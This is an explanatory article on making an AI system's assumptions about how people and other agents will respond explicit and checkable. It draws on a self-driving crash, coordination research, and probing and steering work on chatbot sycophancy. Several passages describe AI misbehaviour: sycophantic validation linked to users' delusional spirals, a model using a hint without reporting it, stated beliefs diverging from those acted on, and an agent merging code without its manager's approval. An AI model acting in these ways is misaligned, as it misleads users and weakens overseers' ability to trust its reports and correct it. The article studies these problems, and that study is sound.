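# Making an AI model's assumptions about how others will respond explicit and checkable

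## What does it mean for a plan to rest on an expected response?

When an AI system acts among people or other AI systems, its results depend partly on what they do next. A driving system that pulls into a lane depends on the drivers behind it, and a coding agent that changes a shared program depends on the manager who reviews the change. A *counterpart* is any person, AI or other actor whose response affects how a plan turns out, and a *response assumption* is whatever the plan takes for granted about that response. Engineers sometimes write these assumptions down, but more often the assumptions are implicit in software or in the numerical weights of a neural network, where nobody can compare them with what the counterpart does. Researchers try to make them explicit by asking the model, training it to predict others, examining its internal workings, and altering what it appears to believe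 to see whether its behaviour changes.

One such assumption failed on 14 February 2016 in Mountain View, California, when a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing hit a city bus. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) reproduces the accident report Google filed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The car had moved to the right side of a wide lane to turn right, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It waited while a few cars passed, then began to edge back toward the centre of the lane at under 2 mph. A bus was approaching from behind at about 15 mph, and the test driver, who saw it in the mirror, believed it would slow or stop. About three seconds later, the car struck the side of the bus. None of the 15 passengers was hurt (Pritchard, 2016, *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*).

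According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), a monthly account by the Google project that later became Waymo, the car had detected the bus but "predicted that it would yield to us" because the car was in front. Google supposed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. Chris Urmson, who led the project, gave a slightly different reason for the prediction in a talk the next month. According to CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus*, he said the car had estimated that the bus had too little room to get through and so would stop.

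Google's engineers replayed the incident and thousands of variations in a simulator. Because they could identify the faulty prediction, they were then able to change the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other traffic. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Urmson as saying that the team also added 3,500 new tests.

### Expected value

Decision theory has a standard account of how a forecast enters a choice. The *expected value* of an action is the sum, over the responses a counterpart might make, of the probability of each response given the action times the payoff if that response occurs:

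EV(action) = Σ P(response | action) × payoff(action, response)

The vertical bar means "given". The action with the highest expected value under a particular forecast is the *best response* to that forecast.

The forecast has to be conditional on the action because counterparts react to what the agent does. The rate at which buses slow down in general is a poor guide to whether a bus driver will slow for a car that noses out in front, and the driver has no reason to slow if the car stays at the kerb. Similarly, a manager who would approve a change when asked may well object to finding it already merged. An agent that uses one approval rate for both cases ignores how its own choice affects the manager's response.

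*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits such a prediction into two factors: how the other actors will act, given the history and the agent's proposed action, and what the world does once everyone has acted. The paper tests language models on both factors using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trained further to follow instructions. With tools such as a code editor, it can work as an agent. After training on recorded games, one model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it had every player's orders, and 20.8% of the time when it had only its own player's. It had learned a good deal about the rules but much less about the players. Diplomacy is a mild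 case because the players move simultaneously and cannot react to an order within the same turn, whereas bus drivers and managers can react.

The best choice can depend heavily on how someone is expected to respond. For example, a coding agent that has finished a change can merge it into the shared program now or ask its manager first. Merging is worth 10 if the manager approves and minus 40 if not. Asking takes some time and is worth 6 for certain. If *p* is the probability that the manager approves of a merge, merging has an expected value of 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 40. Merging is therefore better than asking only when *p* is above 0.92.

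An agent that assumes 95% therefore merges and expects 7.5 points. If the true rate is 80%, merging is worth 0, and the agent gives up 6 points each time compared with asking. If the true rate is 93%, the agent is still wrong about its manager, but merging is worth 6.5 and is still the better choice. A forecast error does harm when it puts the agent's estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, which the payoffs determine.

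An agent might arrive at 95% from how often users approve single steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single step but reject 39% of the plans it presents. With the invented payoffs above, merging is worth 8.5 at a 97% approval rate and minus 9.5 at 61%. An agent that used the single-step rate to predict whether users would approve a plan would therefore expect a gain where it should expect a loss. Anthropic also suspects that many users approve single requests by reflex, so even an accurate 97% may not reflect what they want.

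Passing tests are no safer as a stand-in for approval. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes by AI agents. The maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated *grader*, the process that scores a model's output, here by running tests. That figure already allows for noise in the maintainers' judgement, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The agents could not revise their code after feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate may have changed since. Still, with a 68% chance of approval, the merge in the example has an expected value of minus 6, so an agent with those payoffs should ask first even if its code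 is as good as a human contributor's.

### Forecasts that a policy never computes

The merging agent did its calculations explicitly, but many AI systems do not. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward, and making the actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The policy doesn't have to calculate the probability of anyone's response, but it still fits the counterparts in training, because the rewards depended on how they behaved.

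*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows that a plan can rest on an expected response that nobody specified. The experiments used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked and agents trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. These agents scored very well with their copies and drastically worse with a model that imitated human players. Nobody had given them a theory of their partner, but they acted as though the partner would play as they did. The paper illustrates the mistake with a two-move game in which both players share the payoff. The AI goes left because it expects the human to pick the branch worth 8, but the human picks the other branch and both get 1, the worst result in the game. In a competitive game the same mistake is harmless, since an opponent's blunder only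 helps. Carroll and colleagues hypothesize that this is why self-play could do so well against human experts at Go without exposing the problem.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained self-play agents on a wide variety of layouts and found that they still settled into private conventions. With a new partner in a new layout of a foraging task, these agents earned about half the reward of agents that had also trained with varied partners. The better agents also had an *auxiliary prediction* task, an extra training task that in this case was to predict the next state of the game. Other designers go further and build an explicit model of the other agent to predict its actions. This is called *opponent modelling*, even when the other agent is a partner.

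There is also a mathematical reason to expect forecasts inside capable policies. A *world model* is a model that predicts what will follow from an action, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for several different things. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable goal-directed policy can recover such a model from its choices alone. Suppose an agent achieves every goal of up to *n* successive sub-goals with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate. Then its policy fixes an estimate of each transition probability *P* in its environment, with an error of at most

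√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that reaches 95% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 50 sub-goals must encode an event's probability to within about 8 percentage points if the true probability is 80%.

It is less certain how far this result applies to people. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely and whose probabilities never change, but people learn, so their responses may change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of complete observation. The theorem also establishes nothing about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues note that it shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

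The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and seeing which it pursues, and a similar test works on the merging agent. An observer can gradually raise the certain payoff for asking until the agent stops merging. An agent that acts on a 95% approval rate will switch to asking when that payoff reaches 7.5, and one that acts on 80% will switch at 0. This inference requires knowing the other payoffs. An agent for which a rejected merge counts as minus 20 instead of minus 40 will merge at any approval rate above about 87%. From its behaviour alone, an observer could not tell whether it was too optimistic about the manager or too little concerned about the harm.

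### Explicit and checkable assumptions

A response assumption is *explicit* when it is specific and a person or system recorded it before the outcome. "The bus will probably be fine" is not specific. An explanation the agent gives after a collision comes too late, because the agent can fit it to what happened. A *stated forecast* is a response assumption that a model puts into words or numbers because someone asked or required it to.

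An assumption is *checkable* when some observation could contradict it. "The bus will yield" is nearly checkable, but it leaves open when and by how much. "The bus will begin to brake within one second of the car moving out" specifies a time and an observable action, so a sensor could detect before contact that the assumption had failed. A check like this that runs during operation is an *assumption monitor*. Engineers have since written formal rules for what a self-driving car may assume about other road users.

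Checking a probability forecast takes more than one decision, since a single rejection doesn't contradict a forecast of 95% acceptance. Twenty proposed merges can provide substantial evidence. If the decisions are independent, four or more rejections in twenty would occur less than 2% of the time at a true acceptance rate of 95%, but about 59% of the time at a rate of 80%.

A *scoring rule* turns such comparisons into a grade. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 95% scores 0.0025 when the manager approves and 0.9025 when the manager does not. If the manager approves 80% of the time, an agent that always forecasts 95% will average 0.1825, and one that always forecasts 80% will average 0.16. The true rate scores better on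 average than any other constant forecast, so a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by reporting a probability it doesn't believe.

### Three ways to fail

One rejected merge does not show that the agent's assumption was bad, because even when the agent correctly forecasts a 95% chance of approval, the manager will reject about one merge in twenty. When rejections come too often, any of three faults may be the cause, and an observer who sees only that the agent merged and the manager objected cannot tell which.

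| Failure | Approval rate the agent states | Rate it acts on | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is wrong | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| The stated forecast is not the one used | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| A correct forecast is badly used | 80% | 80%, yet it merges | 80% |

In the bus collision, the vehicle's forecast was wrong. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, reviewed 26 company-filed reports and listed "AV prediction/bus driver" as the contributing factor in this one. Only one other entry mentions the vehicle's prediction. The way to fix a wrong forecast is to get better information about the other party, which is roughly what Google supplied.

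Better information doesn't help an agent that states one forecast and acts on another. This fault is the most awkward for anyone overseeing the agent, because the record looks excellent when a stated 80% gets a good Brier score, even though the agent uses some other number to decide whether to merge. An agent that holds the right forecast and merges anyway needs a better way of choosing. It has a *belief-action gap*, a difference between what it should do given its own beliefs and what it does, which researchers have measured in language models.

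Researchers can identify a wrong forecast by scoring the stated forecasts against outcomes. To tell the remaining two faults apart, they look inside the network. As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to estimate some quantity from those numbers. For example, they might collect activations from a thousand situations in which they know whether the manager would approve, then fit a weighted sum that separates the approvals from the refusals. Here, *internal belief* means whatever a probe can decode about a counterpart. The term doesn't imply that the network is conscious.

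A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Richens and colleagues add that part of the world model may lie in the trained probe itself. Researchers usually test whether the network uses the information by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs. For instance, they might add the direction that the probe associates with a manager's refusal and watch what the agent does. If it stops merging and starts to ask, that is evidence that the decision depends on the expected response. If nothing changes, either the decision depends on something else or the researchers picked the wrong direction, and a single null result cannot show which.

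## Can a model be asked what it assumes about people?

Asking a model what it assumes takes only a prompt, whereas probes and steering require access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. One detailed test of this approach concerns a chatbot's assumptions about its user.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) try to explain *social sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to affirm users excessively. They hypothesize that models misjudge what users want. For example, a model that takes "did I mess up?" as a request for comfort may tell users they did nothing wrong, even when they wanted an honest opinion. The method, *Verbalized Assumptions*, has the model write down what it assumes about the user just before it replies.

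An assumption about what a user wants is slightly different from an assumption about how they will respond. Someone who wants reassurance will probably welcome a validating reply and dislike a blunt one, but the model isn't prompted to predict either reaction. This makes its answers harder to check, since it is unclear what a user could do next that would contradict a score of 0.6 for "seeking validation". Cheng and colleagues instead compared the models' answers with other people's readings of the same messages.

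### The two prompts

The open-ended prompt instructs the model to infer its three most likely "mental models" of the user, give each a name, a description and a probability, and then write its reply. One test message came from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers for a verdict. Someone who visited several supermarkets a day for work had started to park in spaces reserved for groups such as veterans and expectant mothers, and asked how bad this was. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to the user being annoyed by excessive reserved parking, 0.3 to the user suspecting they are in the wrong but wanting reassurance, and 0.2 to the user resenting restrictive social rules.

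Free text is hard to compare across thousands of messages, so in a structured version the model scores nine dimensions from 0 to 1, with a short explanation of each. Five of the dimensions come from a psychological taxonomy of the support people seek. Cheng and colleagues added the other four because they expected these to affect sycophancy. The scores don't have to sum to 1, since a user can want several things at once.

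The table shows the scores that Meta's Llama-70B model gave two messages. In the first, someone asks the Reddit forum whether it was wrong to tell a coworker that being fat is unhealthy. In the second, someone asks which First Lady had a spaniel called Millie and tentatively guesses Laura Bush.

| What the model scores | Expected effect on sycophancy | Coworker message | Spaniel message |
|---|---|---|---|
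| User seeks validation | Raises it | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| User is right | Raises it | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| User knows more about the situation than the model | Raises it | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| User seeks emotional support | Raises it | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| User seeks companionship | Raises it | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| User seeks to belong to a group | Raises it | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| User seeks objectivity | Lowers it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| User seeks information or guidance | Lowers it | 0.3 | 1.0 |
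| User seeks practical help | Lowers it | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the coworker message, the model's scores describe someone who is probably in the wrong and wants an objective view but also validation. Both a frank reply and a soothing one would fit these scores, so they can't be used to predict which one the model will write.

### How well the answers match human readings

Cheng and colleagues tested the open-ended answers by having models list the ten most likely descriptions of the user for each of 90 messages. Crowdworkers saw the first, fifth and tenth descriptions in random order, chose the best and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-70B averaged 3.7. These ratings slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because people rated only the description they had chosen as the best of three. They chose the model's top-ranked description more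 than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The models were evidently better at writing plausible descriptions than at ranking them.

For the structured scores, three annotators rated the same messages on all nine dimensions. Agreement was measured by AUC, the chance that a model scores a message the annotators rated high above one they rated low. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The three largest models averaged about 0.72. They did much better on emotional support (0.90 to 0.92) than on objectivity-seeking (0.60 to 0.69) or practical help (0.59 to 0.67). The smaller models agreed less with the annotators, and those below 7 billion parameters could not reliably produce the required format for the open-ended answers. The annotators had not written the messages and were also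 guessing, so even perfect agreement would not show that a model had understood the user.

In the open-ended answers, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase for the three datasets about personal advice and conflict, appearing in 12 to 16% of answers. On the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini's. The word "validation" appeared in about a quarter of answers for the three datasets but only 2% for a sample of general chatbot use, so the answers depend on the message. These counts don't show that the assumption is wrong, because many people who describe their conduct to a forum and ask whether they are in the wrong may well be hoping for support.

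Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to conversations with users who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had collected the chat logs of 19 such people, many of them from a support group. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-70B score eight transcripts from six such users, each transcript more than 500 turns long. All three models scored the users higher on the dimensions expected to raise sycophancy than on those expected to lower it. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores on the first group of dimensions also rose as the conversations went on. Llama-70B's scores fell on both groups, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

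This is suggestive, but the models scored the conversations afterwards and may not have been the chatbots that took part, so their scores can't establish what those chatbots assumed at the time. The users may also have wanted more companionship as the weeks passed, in which case the rising scores were accurate, though an accurate assumption about what someone wants can still lead to a harmful reply.

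### From stated assumptions to behaviour

If a model's stated assumptions affect its replies, the two should be correlated. Cheng and colleagues had a language model grade replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, hedging instead of taking a clear position, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. The score for the assumption that the user was seeking emotional support correlated with validation at 0.62. The score for the assumption that the user was right correlated with acceptance of the user's framing at 0.47.

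These correlations could arise even if the assumption had no effect, because a distressed message may produce both a high score and a warm reply. To look for a causal link, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the stated scores from the activations of Llama-70B and Llama-8B. They averaged each layer's activations over the message and kept the layer that predicted best. The probes for Llama-70B explained 64% of the variation in scores on average, and 91% for emotional support.

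Only 18 of the 63 probes were trained on the probed model's own scores. The others paired one model's scores with another's activations, such as Gemini's scores with Llama-70B's activations. For Llama-8B, its own scores produced the least accurate probes, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of those scores. Most of the probes therefore show that Llama represents the features of a message that lead some other model to a given score. This is weaker evidence than finding where Llama represents its own assumptions.

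Steering with the probes changed the replies. With all seven emotional-support probes, replies became steadily more validating as the researchers increased the steering strength and less validating as they reduced it. Steering toward "the user wants information" made replies less validating and made the models slightly more willing to challenge the user's framing. The assumption that the user is right was harder to manipulate. Only three of its seven probes had a significant effect on framing, despite the correlation of 0.47.

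Cheng and colleagues also tried the more direct approach of training probes on sycophancy itself and steering with those. This reduced sycophancy by a similar amount but lowered the quality of replies more, as measured by a reward model, a network trained to score replies. Steering on sycophancy lowered the score by up to 0.03, more than half its value, whereas steering on assumptions lowered it by at most 0.008, or about 10%, at moderate strengths. They take this as a sign that assumptions mediate sycophancy. That inference is reasonable, but the result would be the same if the assumption probes simply captured a cleaner direction for emotional tone.

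The researchers expected that steering a model toward "the user seeks objectivity" would make it less sycophantic. Instead, it hedged more, and on factual questions it accepted a user's wrong answer more often. They suggest that reducing the assumption makes replies more opinionated and therefore more direct. In later analyses, they left objectivity-seeking out of the group of dimensions that lower sycophancy, so those results look tidier than they would have under the original prediction.

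The effects on factual errors were generally weak. Most probes made no significant difference to how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user proposed a wrong one. On questions that contained false beliefs about cancer, only two dimensions had a significant effect, and the effects were small. Changing what a model assumes about a patient can't give the model medical knowledge it lacks.

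### What people expect from an AI

A model could be right about what people usually want when they ask for reassurance and still be wrong about what they want from a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 48 questions that implicitly sought validation, such as asking whether an email sounds okay while worrying about having been annoying. Crowdworkers who judged what kind of support the asker was seeking, with no mention of AI, chose emotional or esteem support (validation and reassurance) 94% of the time. Other crowdworkers, who imagined putting the question to an AI system, chose it 58% of the time. For 50 posts from the Reddit forum, the figures were 68% and 54%.

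The models' scores fit the human case better. On the same 48 questions, the average score for validation-seeking was 0.83, compared with 0.34 for versions that asked for objective information. The models could tell the two wordings apart, but they did not account for the user talking to a machine. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to training on conversations between people. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and later training on people's ratings of replies might have the same effect.

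The drop from 94% to 58% probably overstates the effect of talking to an AI, because the two groups answered different questions. One group judged what another person was seeking, and the other said what they would expect to get if they asked an AI. A broader test on 90 messages avoided this problem by changing only the label, from "message" to "user message to an AI". People again expected more information and practical help when the label mentioned an AI. Even at 58%, most people expected reassurance from an AI for questions like these, so a model that always assumed its users wanted facts would be wrong more often than not. The researchers add that what people report expecting may differ from what they prefer.

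### When asking changes the answer

Both prompts have the model write its assumptions before its reply. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so a written assumption that the user is seeking validation can influence the reply. Cheng and colleagues found that replies written after the structured prompt were at least as sycophantic as ordinary ones. In simulated conversations, keeping the earlier assumptions in the history also made later scores for emotional support and companionship rise faster.

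The correlation of 0.62 comes from replies of this kind. It is between the assumption the model stated and what it wrote immediately afterward, and it could be weaker in ordinary use, when nobody asks the model what it assumes.

Other written descriptions of a user can have a similar effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people to test whether this context changed the advice models gave. Adding a short profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, with no significant change for GPT 5.1. The comparison is loose, because a profile adds facts from earlier conversations, whereas a stated assumption mostly restates the current message.

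Asking a model a question can disturb its internal state, even if the subject is trivial. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes to track four emotional states, such as wellbeing and interest, in eight models over ten-turn conversations. At each turn they asked the model to rate its own state from 0 to 9. The question shifted the probe's reading by about 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in an undisturbed conversation, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. The ratings tracked the state after the question far better than the state before it. Where there was a significant link, probe readings taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, while readings taken before it explained 2.0%.

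The models were relatively small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and they answered with a single digit and no reasoning. They were also rating their own states. It is unknown whether a model's assumptions about a user shift in the same way, but when an overseer asks about one, the answer may likewise describe a state that the question produced.

The wording and format of a question also affect a model's answer. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) gave models a few points from an unknown mathematical function and asked them to predict its values at other points. With the same data, models gave different predictions depending on whether they answered each question separately or all together in one list. Answers in a list were more consistent with one another but less faithful to the data, because each answer depended partly on those before it. These differences affected later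 decisions based on the predictions. The structured prompts for Verbalized Assumptions also ask for several scores in one list, so a high score for validation-seeking may influence the scores that follow.

An overseer who wants to know what a coding agent expects of its manager can duplicate the conversation and question the copy while the original carries on, so the question cannot affect the original's decision. In the simulated conversations, Cheng and colleagues obtained similar scores when they collected the assumptions separately from the replies. But the copy's answer comes from a run that made no decision, and it is useful only if it matches what the original agent relied on.

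If the aim is to improve the agent's choices, a question that changes its behaviour may be welcome. The record then applies only to the agent when it answers the question before acting, so it can't be used to explain what the agent did last week, when it wasn't asked.

### Plausible answers and actual causes

The human ratings measure whether an answer is a sensible reading of the message. A model can give a sensible reading even if something else determined its reply, just as the merging agent can state 80% but act on 95%.

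Some evidence suggests that models' stated assumptions often don't match their internal ones. When Cheng and colleagues steered models along assumption probes and then asked for their assumptions, the stated score moved in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes in Llama-70B and 15 of 36 in Llama-8B. In the remaining cases, either the probe had missed the assumption or the model's statement did not reflect a change in its internal state. Lei and Cooper found that models could not always describe consistent biases in their own numerical predictions, such as a preference for straight lines.

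In Martorell and Bianchi's conversations, the models' ratings of their own states correlated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user's state (0.27 to 0.38) as with their third-person ratings of the assistant (0.31 to 0.44). A rating meant to describe one party may largely reflect the tone of the whole conversation.

A model's activations sometimes provide more information than its answers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system trained to answer questions about another model by examining that model's activations. The system outperformed direct prompting and detected that a model had used a hint without reporting it. It could also identify attributes of the user.

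Cheng and colleagues use "assumptions" as shorthand and don't claim that the stated scores are beliefs or internal cognitive states. They acknowledge that steering doesn't show that a single internal assumption exists, because the probes may have captured correlated features of language or some unidentified cause of both the scores and the replies. They leave open whether the scores are calibrated, and they warn against steering every conversation the same way, for instance toward assuming that the user is wrong. They also propose showing users the assumptions so that users can correct them.

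The link between a model's stated beliefs and its replies has so far been weaker in work by other researchers. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) reused both prompts on 300 requests for advice with Qwen3-32B, which the original study had not tested. Their structured prompt covered only the four added dimensions, so it left out emotional support. The correlation between stated beliefs and validating replies was 0.31, and it disappeared in one fine-tuned copy of the model.

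## Can a model be trained to predict others as it plans?

A question put to a finished model gets an answer that may have played no part in its decisions. Developers can instead make prediction part of training, so that the network that learns to act also learns to forecast its counterparts. The usual way is to give one network two outputs. In the coding agent's case, one output would give the probabilities of merging and of asking, and the other the probability that the manager approves. Both outputs draw on the same inner layers, and training reduces a single total:

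total loss = policy loss + λ × prediction loss

A *loss* is a number that training is meant to reduce. The policy loss falls as the agent learns to earn more reward, and the prediction loss falls as its forecasts improve. The weight λ sets how much the prediction loss counts in training.

The prediction loss is often the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to what the counterpart actually did. If the forecast is 95% approval, the loss is 0.05 when the manager approves and 3.0 when the manager refuses. If the true approval rate is 80%, the average loss is 0.64 for a constant forecast of 95% and 0.50 for one of 80%. Cross-entropy is a scoring rule like the Brier score, and training on it pushes the second output toward the true rate.

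The prediction task is auxiliary because its purpose is to improve the policy. Reward may arrive only at the end of a long task, but the model can learn from every action the counterpart takes. Both losses adjust the shared layers, which come to hold information about the counterpart. The policy can use this information, although the formula does not force it to.

### Two early architectures

Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared two architectures for such a network. Both extend A3C, then a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first shares every layer except the last, where it adds an output that predicts the other agent's next action. The second splits partway through into two branches, one that learns to predict the other agent and one that chooses the action. The network multiplies the prediction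 branch's features into the action branch, so the policy can directly use the information behind the prediction.

In a cooperative test, the agent and a teammate had to grasp an object from either side and carry it to a goal, and they could carry it only when both moved in the same direction. The scripted teammate was either hesitant, moving partly at random, or stubborn, preferring a certain path. Prediction made little difference for the first 30,000 episodes. The first architecture then overtook plain A3C, and its lead was statistically significant from episode 60,000 with the hesitant teammate and from episode 90,000 with the stubborn one.

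The competitive test was a two-player version of Pommerman, a game where players try to blow each other up with bombs. Both architectures significantly outscored A3C against a scripted opponent, though only after several million games. They learned to trap the opponent in the path of the flames by blocking its moves, a tactic that A3C never learned.

These counterparts did not learn, so an accurate forecast stayed accurate. The forecast also took only the current situation as input, not the action the agent was about to take. That does no harm when both players move at once, but a manager responds after the agent acts, so the forecast would mix the manager's responses to merges and to requests according to how often the agent made each.

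### Inferring goals and characters

A forecast of another player's next action doesn't explain why that player will take it. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent infers the other player's goal by looking for the goal that would have made the agent itself act the same way. The agent's network takes the situation, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs an action. To form the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the assumed goal until the network gives a high probability to the move that player just made.

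In one game, two players each receive a secret colour and collect coins of three colours. Both gain when either picks up a coin in one of the secret colours, and both lose when either picks up the third colour. Agents with Self Other-Modeling collected significantly more coins in their partner's colour than in the penalised colour, while three baselines without it collected about equal numbers of the two. In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, the Self Other-Modeling agents won 75 to 80% of games against the baselines. Across the games, they settled on the other player's actual goal in roughly 60 to 80% of episodes.

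A person can easily read the inferred goal because it is one item from a short list. The inference's accuracy depends on the assumption that the other player would pursue a goal in the same way as the agent. That assumption was reasonable here because the players had learned the same games by the same method. Raileanu and colleagues left players who behave differently to future work.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) avoided that assumption by training a network, ToMnet, on many agents' past behaviour. The first of its three parts condenses an agent's earlier episodes into a list of numbers that represents its character. The second produces a similar list for its current mental state, and the third combines both lists with the present situation to predict what the agent will do. The lists record what is particular to one agent, while the network's weights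 store what all the training agents have in common. ToMnet learned that agents can act on false beliefs about their surroundings, and according to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), it generalises well to kinds of agent that were not in its training data. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams.

ToMnet learns only by observation, so it may have little evidence for predicting what an agent will do in a new situation. Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, trained a learner that could interfere, for example by removing a block from a wall to see which way the other agent would then walk. The learner was rewarded for changing the other agent's behaviour. It predicted that agent's moves in unfamiliar settings better than ToMnet did, though the comparison put ToMnet at a disadvantage because training used only one fixed task setting.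 The method also has an obvious drawback with people, since a coding agent that learned about its manager this way would make changes just to see how the manager reacted.

### The partner that a self-play agent expects

Self Other-Modeling explicitly assumes that other agents are similar to the agent itself. The self-play agents that Carroll and colleagues trained on a simplified version of Overcooked made a similar assumption, but none of their outputs revealed it. In this game, two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each three-onion soup they cook and deliver. A self-play agent's score with a copy of itself is, in effect, the score to expect if the assumption holds. When paired with a model of human play, the same agents struggled to score as well as an agent that only imitated people.

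The failures show what the agents assumed. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot, so they waited for the human to deliver the soup from it while the human filled the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues also found a way to score an agent's hidden assumption about its partner. If an agent acts as though its partner were a copy of itself, its own policy is its forecast of the partner. They used the self-play policies to predict what real human partners did next and scored the predictions by cross-entropy. The policies predicted people poorly, and simple models that imitated recorded human games did much better. This method checks an agent's assumption without asking the agent anything or changing how it works, but it requires knowing in advance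 what the agent assumes.

In a study with 60 participants, agents that had trained with one of the imitation models scored higher with human partners than the self-play agents did in three of five kitchens, and roughly equalled the best of them in the other two. Their overall advantage was significant (*p* = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. In two kitchens the imitation model was a poor match for people, so training with it still prepared the agent for the wrong behavior. A planner that searched for the best moves against an inaccurate human model got stuck in loops. An inaccurate explicit forecast can make a planner perform worse if the planner relies heavily on it.

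Results with simulated partners need some caution. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitation models with the original human games and found that the models did not cover the full range of human play. Researchers still use Overcooked to test agents with real people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) paired 40 participants with six agents each in two of the more complex kitchens.

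### Prediction in recent systems

The auxiliary loss has changed little since 2019. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applied it to teams whose members see only their surroundings and send each other messages. A small decoder uses each agent's memory to predict its teammates' movements and future rewards, and training adds the squared errors to the policy loss.

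In a simulated football drill with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, the attackers scored in 83.6% of attempts with both predictions and 8.4% with neither. They scored in 73.0% without the reward prediction and 19.1% without the motion prediction, so most of the benefit came from predicting movement. The average improvement over other published methods was smaller, at 16%.

More accurate predictions went with better play. The correlation was higher for reward prediction (0.55) than for motion prediction (0.41), even though removing reward prediction hurt play much less. Huang and colleagues explain that the network already estimates future reward as part of ordinary training, so the extra task adds little. The accuracy of a prediction can therefore correlate with an agent's success even when training the agent to make that prediction contributes little to it.

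All the teammates ran the same network, and a central controller supplied their true movements during training. A system that works with strangers has neither advantage, and the strangers may never reveal the information that would help it most. *EpiAgent* (2026) addresses this problem of hidden information with a language model that plays bargaining games and poker. It trains the model to write a useful hypothesis about its opponent and to act on it, whereas other systems prompt a model to write such a hypothesis at decision time or fine-tune it on opponents' action probabilities.

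Each player has a hidden persona. A bargainer, for instance, may be patient, balanced or in a hurry to close. Before it acts, the model writes down which persona it thinks the opponent has. The reward for this hypothesis is the log-probability of what the model observes next, given the hypothesis, so a persona that better predicts the opponent's reply scores higher. Training never reveals the opponent's true persona, and it alternates between improving the hypotheses and improving the actions.

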